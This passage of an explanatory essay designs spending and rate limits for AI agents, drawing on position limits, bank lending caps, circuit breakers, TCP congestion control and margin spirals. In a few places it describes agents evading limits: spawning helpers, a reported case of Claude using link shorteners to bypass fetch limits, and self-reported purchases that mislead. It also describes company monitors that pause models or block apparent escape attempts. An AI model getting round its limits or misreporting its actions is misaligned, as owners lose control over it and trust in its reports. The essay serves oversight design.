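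The same distinction applies to the manufacturer's agent. Spending $4,000 on components that the factory needs to fill signed customer orders reduces the risk of running short, while spending it on components in the hope that prices will rise adds risk. An owner could exempt the first kind of purchase from the agent's limit, but should check its purpose against the factory's order book rather than rely on the agent's description.

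### Whether position limits work

The 2011 and 2020 rules rest on different readings of the law. In 2011 the CFTC held that Congress had ordered it to set limits as a precaution, without first showing that speculation was doing harm. CME Group, which runs several of the exchanges, argued that the agency had to find limits necessary before imposing any. In 2020 the CFTC did find them necessary for all 25 commodities, because the futures contracts are important to the physical markets and the commodities are important to the economy. Those are good reasons to want to protect these markets, but they don't show that position limits would do so.

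The agency had also studied earlier increases in the limits. It concluded that the increases had a modest overall effect and that other factors had probably caused any changes in market performance. Supporters of higher limits can take this as a sign that raising them is safe, but it is equally consistent with the limits having made little difference in the first place.

No one has strong evidence for a particular number either. Better Markets, an advocacy group, wanted spot-month limits to start from 10% of deliverable supply. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which represents dealers, wanted limits for the other months that were mostly 18% to 191% higher than those proposed. The CFTC rejected the 10% figure as unsupported, but its own case for 25% rests on long use and the argument about squeezes, and it accepts that a range of levels could work. The reasons for tying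 these limits to the market are therefore much stronger than the reasons for any exact percentage. The same will be true for an owner who sets an agent's limit at 1% of turnover.

### Banks and their own capital

Bank lending rules tie the limit to the resources of the party taking the risk. A US national bank may generally lend a single borrower no more than 15% of its own capital, which is roughly what would be left for its owners after it paid everyone else. It may lend another 10% if easily sold collateral fully covers the extra amount.

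The main concern behind limits on lending to a single borrower is that one failed borrower could bring down the bank. Under the basic limit of 15% of capital, at least seven borrowers would have to default, each owing the maximum and repaying nothing, to wipe out the bank's capital, whether it has $10 million or $10 billion. A limit based on the size of the loan market wouldn't give the smaller bank this protection. But the larger bank's limit is a thousand times as high, and it doesn't account for what a loan of that size might do to anyone else.

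The limit is updated only at intervals. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, requires a bank to calculate its limit from its capital at the end of each quarter and whenever it moves between the categories regulators use to grade banks, such as from "adequately capitalized" to "undercapitalized". The regulator can also order more frequent calculations. An owner who recalculates an agent's limit every 30 days could likewise require an extra review after a large loss.

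Suppose a bank with $100 million of capital lends a builder $14 million, which is within its $15 million limit. The bank then loses $20 million on other business, and at the next calculation the limit drops to $12 million. The loan is now $2 million over the limit, but the bank hasn't broken the law. The regulator treats the loan as "nonconforming". The bank ordinarily can't lend the builder more. It doesn't have to demand the extra $2 million immediately, but it must make reasonable efforts to bring the loan back within the limit, unless doing so would be unsafe for the bank.

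The rule is stricter when a loan exceeds the limit because its collateral has lost value. The bank then normally has 30 days to fix the problem. An owner who gives an agent a percentage limit should likewise decide in advance what happens when the limit falls below the size of something the agent already holds. The owner can block new purchases, order a gradual reduction or force an immediate sale.

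### How the 1988 trading halts went out of date

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by almost 23%. The next day, the volume of orders nearly shut the markets down. The exchanges responded in 1988 with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a steep fall. Trading would halt when the Dow dropped 250 points below the previous day's close, and again at 400.

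Levitt (1998), in *Testimony of Arthur Levitt, Chairman, U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, told the Senate that the Dow stood at 2,137 when the rules began. A 250-point fall was then about 12%. As share prices rose over the following years, 250 points became a much smaller percentage of the index.

| Date | First trigger | Share of the Dow |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points | 12% |
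| July 1996 | 250 points | 4.5% |
| January 1997 | 250 points | 3.7% |
| 27 October 1997 | 350 points | 4.5% |

*Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff report from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, notes that the government group behind the original triggers had expected quarterly reviews to keep them near 12% and 20% of the Dow. But the triggers stayed the same for more than eight years. Regulators began pressing for an increase in 1995, but the exchanges had to agree on one and submit it for approval. The new triggers of 350 and 550 points took effect in early 1997. According to Levitt, they equalled 5.4% and 8.5% of the Dow at the time, less than half the original percentages.

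On 27 October 1997 the Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., which stopped trading for half an hour, the first halt under the rules. At 3:30 p.m. the loss reached 550 points, the second trigger, and the markets closed for the day 30 minutes early. If the first trigger had still been worth 12% of the index, it would have been about 926 points that day, and the Dow's 554-point fall would not have stopped trading.

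Every firm that the SEC staff interviewed thought the first trigger was too low. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the market was still orderly. Most firms found the first halt harmless but not very useful. The early close did more harm. One firm lost over $1 million because it couldn't close out an options position, and the staff thought the approaching close might have made prices fall faster.

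This limit became too strict because the market grew, as the manufacturer's $500 limit would if the business grew tenfold. A fixed limit becomes too loose when the thing it should be compared with shrinks, as happened with oats. A limit that is too strict keeps stopping the agent, so owners are more likely to notice it than one that is too loose.

Trading capacity had grown along with share prices. Levitt told the Senate that the 608 million shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange the day after the 1987 crash had strained the market's systems. Ten years later, they handled 1.2 billion in a day without coming close to their capacity. A trigger kept at 12% would have adjusted for higher share prices but not for better computers, so a percentage can also become outdated if the reason for choosing it changes.

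### From points to percentages

In April 1998 the exchanges adopted triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%. Levitt had testified that if the first two had been in force since 1915, only the crashes of 1929 and 1987 would have set them off.

At the start of every quarter, the New York Stock Exchange converted the percentages into points, using the Dow's average closing value over the previous month. Traders then had a fixed number for the next three months, and it couldn't be more than about a quarter out of date. Unlike the reviews expected in 1988, this recalculation was part of the rule, so the exchanges didn't have to reach a new agreement each time.

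Even resetting a limit every three months can be too slow in a crisis. The Dow averaged about 11,100 in September 2008, so the first trigger for the last quarter of that year, meant to be 10%, was set at 1,100 points. On 20 November, with the market under severe strain, the index closed at 7,552. A 1,100-point drop from there would have been a 14.6% fall, which made the trigger much harder to reach.

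The exchanges removed this delay in 2013. The triggers are now falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, a broader index of about 500 large companies. The exchanges recalculate the levels every day from the previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% pauses trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The 7% trigger paused trading four times in March 2020.

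Daily recalculation keeps the percentage accurate, but it doesn't protect against a slow decline. Since 1988 the rules have measured each fall from the previous day's close, so an index that fell by 6.9% on five days in a row would lose 30% without triggering a halt. That is acceptable for a rule meant to catch a panic within one day, but an owner who wants to stop an agent from losing its money gradually also needs a limit measured from an older value that doesn't reset every day.

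## What rate limits in computer networks show

The US stock exchanges took 25 years to move from a limit set at a fixed number of points to a percentage limit they recalculate every day. A computer sending a file over the internet may recalculate its own limit many times a second. Fixed limits are also common in networks, and engineers have spent decades working out when each kind fails.

### The token bucket

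Many services use a fixed limit called a token bucket. The tokens here are just counters. The bucket starts full, with b tokens, and each request uses one. The service adds new tokens at a steady rate r and discards any that would take the total above b. If the bucket is empty, a request waits or fails.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent calls a supplier's price service, which gives it a bucket of 10 tokens and a refill of one per second.

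| Time | Tokens in bucket | Requests sent | Accepted | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 s | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 s | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 60 s | 10 | 12 | 10 | 0 |

In the 52 seconds before the last burst, 52 new tokens arrived, but the bucket had room for only seven. Even after a week without sending any requests, an agent can send only ten at once.

Over any period of length t, the agent can use whatever was in the bucket at the start, which is at most b, plus whatever drips in, which is at most r × t. The most it can send is therefore

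b + r × t

That comes to 70 requests in a minute here. The bound stays the same however rich or successful the agent becomes.

The same arithmetic works for money. A bucket that holds $500 and refills at $500 a day allows less than $501 in any two minutes, so the agent can't double its spending around midnight as it can under a daily cap that resets then. Over a full day, it can still spend $1,000 by using the full bucket and then the refill. A rolling 24-hour window like Cobo's would limit it to $500, but an agent that spent everything at once would have to wait a day to buy anything else, while the bucket would refill by about $21 an hour.

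Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that the company uses a token bucket for its API, which other programs use to call its models. The company may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second, so a short burst can fail even when the total for the minute is low.

Counting requests can also mislead. *Handling Overload*, a chapter of Google's book on keeping large services running, says the company learned "the hard way" that queries per second are a poor measure of load, because some queries use far more resources than others and the ratios change. Google prefers to measure processor time. A count of tool calls would have the same flaw for the manufacturer, since forty look-ups in a price list would count the same as forty restarts of a production server.

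Google's example of customer quotas also shows how fixed limits can add up to more than the total available. A service with 10,000 processors promises four customers up to 13,000 between them, plus 500 for every other user, and relies on them not all using their full quotas at once. Ten helper agents that run the same model are more likely than unrelated customers to reach their limits together, because one misleading price could make them all buy at once. Anthropic lets a customer divide its account into workspaces with separate limits, but the limit for the whole organisation still applies if the workspace limits add up to more. An owner of several agents could likewise limit their combined total as well as each agent.

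### How TCP finds its limit

Nobody could choose a good fixed limit for every sender on the internet, because the capacity available to each one depends on what all the others are sending. TCP, the set of rules that governs much of the internet's traffic, instead uses a limit that changes with network conditions. The sender splits its data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. The limit, called the congestion window, is the amount of unacknowledged data the sender may have in transit. The receiver also announces a limit, and under the standard *TCP Congestion Control* (Allman, Paxson and Blanton, 2009), the smaller of the two applies.

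A new connection doubles its window every round trip, the time it takes for a packet to arrive and its acknowledgement to come back. Engineers call this phase slow start. After that, the sender adds about one packet to the window per round trip as long as every packet arrives. When a packet goes missing, the sender treats this as a sign of congestion and cuts the window, traditionally by half. This rule is usually called additive increase, multiplicative decrease.

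Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 22 packets per round trip. Sender A has been running for a while and has a window of 19 packets, while B has just started its slow growth with a window of 3. For simplicity, suppose both detect every overload and halve their windows at the same time.

| Round | A | B | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 3 | 22 | Each adds 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 24 | Overload, both halve |
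| 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 | Each adds 1 per round |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 24 | Overload, both halve |
| 9 | 8 | 4 | 12 | Each adds 1 per round |
| 15 | 14 | 10 | 24 | Overload, both halve |
| 16 | 7 | 5 | 12 | Each adds 1 per round |
| 22 | 13 | 11 | 24 | Overload, both halve |

A's window is 16 packets larger than the other sender's at the first overload, then 8, 4 and 2 packets larger at the next three. The gap shrinks because halving both windows halves it, while adding one packet to each leaves it unchanged. The two senders end up with nearly equal shares, although neither has information about the link's capacity or the other's existence.

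*Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) explains why other simple rules fail. In their model, the network sends all users the same one-bit signal to either increase or decrease. If the two senders above subtracted three packets at each overload instead of halving, A would always stay 16 packets ahead of B. If they used multiplication to increase their windows as well as to decrease them, A's window would always be five times the size of B's.

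They measured fairness among n users with loads x₁ to xₙ as

F = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

This equals 1 when all loads are equal and 1/n when one of the n users has everything. At the four overloads in the table it is 0.69, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. Chiu and Jain studied rules in which a user's next load is a linear function of the present one. They proved that such rules can bring users to full use and equal shares from any starting point, with only that one bit of information, only if cuts are multiplicative and increases include a constant amount. Of the increases that work, the purely additive one reaches equal shares fastest.

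Larger steps get to the right level sooner but overshoot it by more. The proof also assumes that every sender gets the same signal at the same time. Gorinsky and Vin (2002) call this a well-known unrealistic assumption in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*. On a real link, one sender may lose a packet while another loses none.

A percentage limit like the 5% rule is multiplicative in both directions, since a 10% gain or loss in holdings changes it by 10%. Suppose two agents with $50,000 and $10,000 trade in the same small market. If they earn the same returns, the richer one's limit will always be five times the other's, however crowded the market becomes. Equal shares matter to anyone who runs the market, though perhaps not to the owner of either agent.

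TCP bases each connection's sending limit on how much data the network has recently delivered, not on how much the sender has waiting. A company with a million files to send gets no higher limit per connection than a student with ten, but the company can open more connections, each with its own limit. An agent can get around a per-agent limit in the same way by using helpers.

### Allowances that expire

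A window of 80 packets is good evidence of network capacity while the sender is filling it. If the sender stops transmitting, other traffic may take up that capacity, and the window size becomes out of date.

*TCP Congestion Window Validation* (Handley, Padhye and Floyd, 2000) proposed letting unused allowance expire. A sender that stops completely would halve its window roughly once per round trip, from 80 packets to 40, 20 and 10. One that keeps sending but uses at most 20 of its 80 packets would move the window halfway towards 20 each time, to 50 and then 35. The window could grow only when the sender had filled it. The method also records the old level, so a sender with more to send can repeatedly double its window until it reaches three quarters of that level, after which slow growth resumes.

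Handley and colleagues tested this on an emulated modem link with room for only five waiting packets. A user typed for a while and then listed a fairly large file. Under the ordinary rules, every acknowledgement during the typing had enlarged the window, so the file's data went out in one burst and most of it was lost. With expiry, the transfer finished about 30% faster. In a second test, the modem could queue many more packets. Both versions finished at the same time, but the ordinary one raised the round-trip time to about five seconds. The tighter limit did not slow the transfer in either test.

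Fairhurst, Sathiaseelan and Secchi (2015), in *Updating TCP to Support Rate-Limited Traffic*, concluded that the method was too cautious for many programs that send data in bursts. To protect their windows, some programs sent "padding", dummy data that served only to keep their sending rate up. An agent that spends its whole monthly allowance to avoid losing it does the same thing with money.

The replacement that Fairhurst and colleagues designed adds a grace period. If a sender's recent use falls below half of its window, the window stays where it is for up to five minutes and can't grow unless the sender fills it. After that, the sender halves it. If a packet is lost during the grace period, the sender bases its cut on its recent use instead of the full window. A sender with a window of 80 that had been using 10 would drop to about 5, whereas ordinary halving would leave it with 40. Fairhurst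 and colleagues say there is no ideal length for the grace period. They chose five minutes because it is longer than the pauses in common applications but not much longer than an internet path usually stays stable. Conditions on a wireless link can change within seconds.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, classes this method as experimental and the 2000 version as historic. A simpler rule is closer to becoming a standard, and its draft had been submitted for publication by June 2026. *Increase of the Congestion Window when the Sender Is Rate-Limited* (Welzl, Henderson and colleagues, 2026) would cap the window during slow start at twice the most data the sender has had in transit since the window was last cut. In the draft's example, a sender starts with a window of 10 packets, sends 10, pauses and then sends 4 more. Without the cap,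 its window reaches 24, although it has never had more than 10 packets in transit. With the cap, the window stops at 20.

A cap of this kind would have slowed the rise in the manufacturer's limit from $500 to $4,925 under monthly reviews. If the limit could never exceed twice the agent's largest recent order, and the agent never placed an order above $500, the limit would have stopped rising at $1,000. But the cap has no effect on an agent that always orders the maximum.

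A further problem is whether a new connection can reuse the allowance of one that has ended. In May 2026 the task force published a standard for this, *Careful Resume* (Kuhn, Stephan and colleagues, 2026). The new connection starts with the usual small window while it checks that the route looks unchanged and the saved figures haven't expired. If it finds no congestion, it may jump to at most half of the old window. If packets then go missing, it falls back to a window no larger than a fresh start would have given it. Over a satellite link, this could cut a 5.3-megabyte transfer from nine seconds to four.

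An owner is in a similar position when a developer replaces the model behind an agent that has a long record. The old limit is some evidence about the new version, and the owner could restore half of it after a trial at the starting level. Kuhn and colleagues also allow only one connection at a time to use a given saved window. A similar rule would stop five agents from each claiming a higher limit based on the same $10,000.

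### Adaptive throttling

When a service is overloaded, it can refuse requests, but refusing takes work too. For a simple look-up, it can cost nearly as much as answering. Google therefore has the programs that call its services hold back some of their own requests. Each one keeps two counts for the last two minutes: the requests it tried to make and those the service accepted. It then drops new requests before sending them with probability

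p = max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1))

Apache Beam, an open-source system for processing data, includes this formula in its code. K is a constant, which Google usually prefers to set to 2. With K at 2, the caller drops nothing if the service accepted at least 50 of the last 100 requests. It drops about 20% of new requests if the service accepted 40, about 79% if it accepted 10, and about 99% if it accepted none. The 1 in the denominator keeps the probability of dropping a request below 100%, so the caller still sends an occasional request to test whether the service has recovered.

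Once the caller is holding back, the number it actually sends is roughly

requests × (1 − p) ≈ K × accepts

With K at 2, the service refuses one request for each one it accepts. Setting K to 1.1 would reduce that to one refusal for every ten accepted, but Google tolerates the extra refusals because callers find out sooner with K at 2 when conditions improve.

This limit can't permanently tighten or loosen. Trouble stops affecting the formula two minutes after it ends, and a long clean record doesn't raise a caller's limit. The short window suits a service whose condition can change within a minute, and the throttling helps reduce the retry storms that can follow an outage.

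### What a provider's usage tiers protect

Companies that sell access to language models also limit how much each customer may use, and these limits rise in steps called tiers. The table combines OpenAI's *Rate limits* with Anthropic's published tiers.

| Provider | Tier | How a customer qualifies | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Free | Supported country | $100 |
| OpenAI | Build | $5 of credit bought in total | $500 |
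| OpenAI | Launch | $100 of credit bought in total | $5,000 |
| OpenAI | Grow | $500 of credit bought in total | $200,000 |
| Anthropic | Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 |
| Anthropic | Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 |
| Anthropic | Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 |

New Anthropic customers may begin below these levels, and the largest can negotiate limits with no monthly cap.

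OpenAI sets a customer's tier by the total credit the customer has ever bought, and raises the tier automatically. A customer that has bought $500 of credit may spend up to $200,000 a month, 400 times its total purchases. Unlike a TCP window, which shrinks within minutes when a connection is idle, this total doesn't fall when the customer stops buying, so a customer that buys $500 of credit and then does nothing for two years still meets the threshold.

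According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, customers can't raise their limits by making a deposit or purchase. They can ask for higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones. Fairhurst and colleagues happen to use the same fraction to decide whether recent evidence still supports a congestion window.

Both companies say their limits are meant to prevent abuse and share capacity fairly among customers. OpenAI also mentions the total load on its systems, and Anthropic mentions fraud and accidental overspending. The tiers are reasonable tools for those purposes. A new account with a stolen credit card can't use much of the service on its first day, and a bug that calls the model in an endless loop is eventually cut off. Customers can also set lower limits of their own. OpenAI offers an alert that only notifies the customer and a hard limit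 that blocks further requests.

The tiers do little to protect people affected by what an agent does with the model's answers. On OpenAI's Build tier, a customer can make 5,000 requests a minute to the company's main models. If the manufacturer's agent needs ten requests to place an order, it could place 500 orders a minute, worth $250,000 at $500 each. The agent might need a dozen requests to sell a faulty pressure valve. Both are ordinary traffic for a provider managing capacity.

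A higher tier isn't evidence that an agent has behaved well, either. An agent with permission to buy model credit for its owner could move a new OpenAI account to the top tier with one $500 purchase, which is within the manufacturer's limit. The agent would still need money to use the higher cap, but the cap would no longer restrain it much.

OpenAI also limits how fast traffic may grow, which is closer to what an owner needs. It advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Faster growth can trigger an error even if the customer is well within its other limits. At that pace, traffic takes about two and a half hours to grow from one million to 40 million tokens a minute. A 5% limit doesn't restrict how fast it can grow, so a single large deposit can multiply it instantly.

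### How a harmful act differs from a lost packet

TCP can adjust its limit so well because it often overloads the link. Senders keep sending more until they cause an overload, rather than settling at a safe level below capacity, and each overload shows where the limit should be. In the two-sender example, this happens every seven rounds, or almost three times a second if a round trip takes 50 milliseconds. An owner can't reasonably set an agent's limit this way, because that would mean raising it until the agent hurts someone and then cutting it in half.

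An agent's failures may also be too rare to guide changes to its limit. Suppose the manufacturer starts with a $500 limit, adds $10 after every clean order and halves the limit after a bad one. If one order in a thousand goes badly wrong, the limit will reach about $10,500, on average, before the first failure. Halving it would still leave a limit more than ten times the original. Google found a milder version of this problem with adaptive throttling, which may not work well for programs that send requests only occasionally, because each has too few recent results to base its throttling on.

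Delay makes this worse because, as Chiu and Jain noted, feedback becomes less useful the longer it takes to arrive. If the agent places 20 orders a day and the bad one is discovered after 90 days, the limit will have risen by another $18,000. TCP usually detects a lost packet within a second or so and resends it, but the damage from an exploded boiler can't be undone.

TCP also depends on honest reports. Welzl and colleagues point out that its congestion control relies on the receiver to acknowledge data properly. Encryption can stop an outsider from forging acknowledgements, but it doesn't help if the receiver sends false ones. An agent that reports on its own purchases is both sender and receiver. JPMorgan's traders had a similar advantage when they priced their own positions. Approvals from honest people can mislead too. If an owner approved requests as readily as Claude Code users do,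 and counted those approvals as "accepts" in Google's formula, the formula would almost never slow the agent down.

Some of an agent's actions resemble sending packets. If a supplier's website refuses a call because it is busy, the agent finds out at once, the refusal does little harm, and the supplier has no reason to lie about it. A limit that adjusts to recent refusals is a sensible way to control how often the agent calls that website, but it would be a poor way to control payments.

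Expiry is easier to transfer, because it doesn't depend on failures. The owner can look up the agent's largest order in the payment records and lower a limit that the agent hasn't come close to reaching for months. The main difficulty is choosing the expiry period. If the manufacturer buys $5,000 of stock every spring, a limit that expires after three months will block that order each year, and someone will have to approve it.

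## What happens when limits tighten during an incident

Suppose the manufacturer's agent starts paying a fake supplier at 10 p.m., one order every half hour, and the owner doesn't notice until 6 a.m. Under the fixed limit, 16 payments of $500 cost $8,000. Another rule could halve the limit each time the bank flags a payment as suspicious. If the bank flagged every payment, they would be $500, $250, $125 and so on, and the total would stay below $1,000 however long the owner took to notice.

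Software can cut a limit in the hours before anyone knows there is a problem, much as TCP cuts its window after a lost packet. AI companies have begun to do this with their own agents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has new monitoring tools meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that scans a model's actions during tests. If an action looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, the system blocks it, ends the task and alerts a human.

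Automatic cuts can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. Suppose a pause costs the manufacturer $200 in late deliveries and prevents a $4,000 loss when the alarm is genuine. Pausing then pays off on average if more than one alarm in 20 is genuine. But if the bank flags nothing, the halving rule allows the same 16 payments of $500 as the fixed limit.

### Limits that force a sale

When the 5% limit falls from $500 to $400, the agent places smaller orders but keeps everything it has already bought. Tightening a limit on how much the agent may hold can force it to sell.

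Suppose an agent trades with borrowed money under a leverage limit of 5, so its position may be worth at most five times its own money. It has $10,000 of its own and a $50,000 position. The price falls 4%, which costs the agent $2,000. It now has $8,000 of its own and a $48,000 position, but the limit allows only $40,000, so it must sell $8,000. Each dollar it loses shrinks the position by $1 and the largest permitted position by $5, so it must sell $4 for each dollar lost.

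If that sale lowers the price by another 1%, the remaining $40,000 position loses $400, and the agent must sell $1,600 more. If the price keeps falling by 1% for every $8,000 sold, the next sale is only $304, and later sales are negligible.

The result is very different if five agents hold the same position under the same limit, because they all sell at once and each agent's sales lower the price for the other four.

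| Round | One agent: own money | One agent: must sell | Each of five: own money | Each of five: must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 2 | $7,600 | $1,600 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| 3 | $7,524 | $304 | $4,500 | $6,000 |
| 4 | $7,510 | $57 | $3,656 | $3,375 |
| 5 | $7,507 | $11 | $3,271 | $1,542 |

The single agent ends with about $7,500, and the price ends about 5% below where it started. The five agents end with about $3,000 each, and they turn a 4% fall in the price into a fall of about 20%.

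Each agent's limit is sensible on its own. Without it, an agent with $8,000 and a $48,000 position would lose all its own money if the price fell by another sixth, and the lender would bear any further loss. Trouble arises when many agents' limits tighten together, which is likely if the agents run the same model under the same rule.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, modelled two loops of this kind. In a loss spiral, falling prices reduce traders' own money, so they sell, which lowers prices further. In a margin spiral, lenders also raise margin requirements as the market becomes harder to trade in. A leverage limit of 5 is the same as a margin requirement of 20%, where traders must put up a fifth of the position themselves. If the lender raises this to 25% after the first fall in the example, the agent with $8,000 can hold only $32,000, and its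 first forced sale doubles to $16,000. In the model, a tiny drop in traders' funding can suddenly make trading much harder.

The spiral can begin with a limit that loosened in good times. *The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (2014) describes investors whose permitted leverage depends on measured risk. In calm markets they can borrow more, and their buying pushes prices up. When volatility rises, the limit tightens and they sell to meet it, because selling is usually easier and quicker than raising new money. In this model, the cycle continues without outside shocks because each boom sets up the next fall.

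One automated example is the lending system for Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar, which people borrow by putting up cryptocurrency as collateral. *While Stability Lasts* (2020) recounts that the price of ether, a major form of collateral, fell by about 50% on 12 March 2020 and set off a wave of liquidations. Borrowers need Dai to repay their debts, so a rush to repay can raise its price and make repayment more expensive. Dai did trade well above a dollar, even though its collateral had become riskier. Based on its model, the paper attributes the high price to a spiral of debt reduction.

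Forced selling doesn't always feed on itself, though. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (2026) simulated leveraged traders in a market where prices tend to return to an underlying value. A direct shock could set off forced selling, but stress spreading from another market added almost nothing through this channel, because forced sellers could sell at close to the normal price. The follow-up, *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026), weakened the pull towards the underlying value and found crises. Their onset depended on the margin buffer, the gap between what traders have put up and the minimum they must keep.

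An owner has little influence over other traders but can choose the size of the buffer. If the agent with $10,000 holds a $30,000 position instead of $50,000, the price has to fall by about 17% before a leverage limit of 5 forces a sale. The smaller position also earns less when prices rise. Standard bearings, which many factories will buy at close to the list price, need a smaller buffer than surplus fittings with only two or three possible buyers.

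### Margin calls in March 2020

The market reaction to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic shows how much limits can tighten automatically. Clearing houses stand between the buyer and seller in a trade and guarantee that both will pay. They collect variation margin to cover losses already incurred and initial margin to cover losses that might follow if a trader defaults. Raising initial margin works like lowering a leverage limit.

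Three international bodies that set standards for banks, payment systems and securities markets (BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO) surveyed the clearing houses. Their *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025) reports that initial margin rose by about $300 billion, or 40%, between the end of February and the middle of March 2020. It rose by 62% at clearing houses for exchange-traded derivatives and by more than 300% at those for shares, but by only about 20% for interest-rate swaps and foreign exchange. Traders also had to cover their losses through variation margin calls, the largest of which came to $140 billion on 9 March, according to the Bank for International Settlements press release *BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO finalise analysis of margining practices during the March 2020 market turmoil* (2022).

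These figures measure how much cash traders had to find, but not how much they sold to raise it. Some of the increase in initial margin came from heavier trading rather than stricter requirements. Markets also held up reasonably well, without widespread fear that traders would fail to pay each other, and the extra margin may have helped.

How much a clearing house raised margin depended partly on how much it had required in calmer times. One remedy is therefore to require more in advance. Some clearing houses, for example, raise margin before an election so that they don't have to raise it as much if prices then swing. Around 40% of those surveyed had an internal standard for these increases, typically a cap on how much margin could rise over a number of days. Such a cap gives traders time but can leave the clearing house with too little protection while risk is rising.

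The standard setters' ten proposals of January 2025 mostly concern predictability and do not include a universal cap on margin increases. Under the proposals, clearing houses would offer simulators that show what margin would be under past and hypothetical crises, publish a standard measure of how strongly margin responds to volatility, and write down who may override the model and when. Before this, about 76% of clearing houses offered simulators of some sort, but only 46% of the intermediaries surveyed had the data and tools to estimate a margin call before it arrived. The standard setters let the relevant bodies decide how to implement the proposals.

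The manufacturer can do a simpler version of this. Before switching on a live limit, the owner can test it against last year's accounts to see what it would have done in the worst week. If the rule would have halved the limit on a Tuesday and forced the agent to sell stock that the factory used on Thursday, the rule needs a slower cut or a bigger buffer.

### Tasks stopped halfway

Lowering an agent's limit can do damage even when it doesn't force the agent to sell anything. Suppose the agent orders custom brackets for $900, half as a deposit and half on delivery. Each $450 payment is within its limit of $500, which is 5% of its holdings. The agent then loses money on another deal, its holdings drop to $8,000 and the limit falls to $400. It can't make the second payment, even though the owner would have been happy for it to do so, and the factory it buys for may lose the deposit and get no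 brackets.

The owner can avoid this by checking the full $900 when the agent places the order, then allowing the second payment even if the limit has since dropped. The order would then have needed approval at the start, which is arguably right, since the agent was committing $900 either way. The exception should cover only the named supplier and the agreed amount. Otherwise, a compromised agent could describe any payment as the second half of an earlier order.

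Changes to computer systems are harder to treat this way. Suppose the agent is updating the software on 40 machines in the factory, and an alarm causes it to lose permission to make changes when only 20 are done. If the old and new versions can't exchange data, the factory is worse off than if the agent had updated all the machines or none. Similarly, in Krakovna and colleagues' example of the open front door, a limit that stops the agent after it opens the door also stops it from closing the door before the wind knocks over the vase.

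Tightening an agent's limits can also delay repairs. Suppose an agent enters wrong prices for 200 products, which triggers a rule that cuts its limit from 200 changes an hour to 10. Restoring the old prices now takes 20 hours, and customers see wrong prices in the meantime. But letting the agent keep all its permissions during the cleanup is also risky, because whatever caused the errors may still be affecting it. The owner could instead allow the agent only to restore earlier prices from a log, and could also reserve a separate allowance of changes for repairs.

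Whether to stop an agent immediately therefore depends on what it is in the middle of doing. Anthropic's blocker ends the whole task, which is reasonable in a test, where an unfinished task seldom affects anyone outside. Stopping immediately is also right when an agent is paying a suspected fraudster. During the software update, it might be better for the agent to finish or undo the update on the current machine, start no others and call a person.

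### When refused requests come back

Tightening a rate limit to reduce the load on a service can increase the load if the programs calling the service retry refused requests.

Suppose the supplier's price service can do 100 units of work a second. Answering a request takes one unit, and refusing one takes half a unit. Callers make 80 new requests a second, which is within capacity, and they try each request up to four times. Then a brief surge pushes the load to 150 attempts a second. The service answers 50 and refuses 100, which uses all its capacity.

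With two thirds of attempts failing, callers make an average of 2.4 attempts per request, so the load rises to about 193 a second. More attempts then fail and are retried, and the load soon reaches 320 a second, or four attempts for each of the 80 new requests. Just refusing that many would take 160 units of work, so the service answers none of them. This overload, which engineers call a retry storm, continues after the surge ends, even though the surge may have lasted only a few seconds, because the retries alone are now enough to sustain it.

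In this example, the service catches up by itself only while the load stays below about 122 attempts a second. A provider that cuts its limits during an incident can push the load past that level, because it refuses requests it would otherwise have answered.

If each caller tried only twice, the load could never exceed 160 attempts a second, and the service would gradually recover. If callers limited retries to 10% of their new requests, the load would be at most 88 attempts a second. Callers can also wait longer after each refusal and randomize the delay so that they don't all retry at once.

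Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If the agent tries a task four times, its ordering tool tries each call four times, and the tool's network library tries each request four times, one task can produce 64 requests. Only one layer should retry, and the agent may be the worst choice, because each of its retries also uses tokens and money on another call to the language model.

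An agent can also respond to a refusal by looking for a way around the limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A rate limit that counts only calls through the usual tool wouldn't count requests sent another way, so an owner who sees calls drop after lowering the limit should check whether the agent has been sending them by another route.

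### The rush before a halt

Anyone who knows that a limit is about to tighten has a reason to act first. Suppose the manufacturer freezes all purchases once the agent's losses for the week reach $2,000. After losing $1,900, an agent that still needs parts for Friday might order them immediately, at whatever price it can get. The rule would then have caused a bad purchase just before it took effect. Economists call this a magnet effect when it happens in markets, where an approaching trading halt can draw prices towards the level that triggers it.

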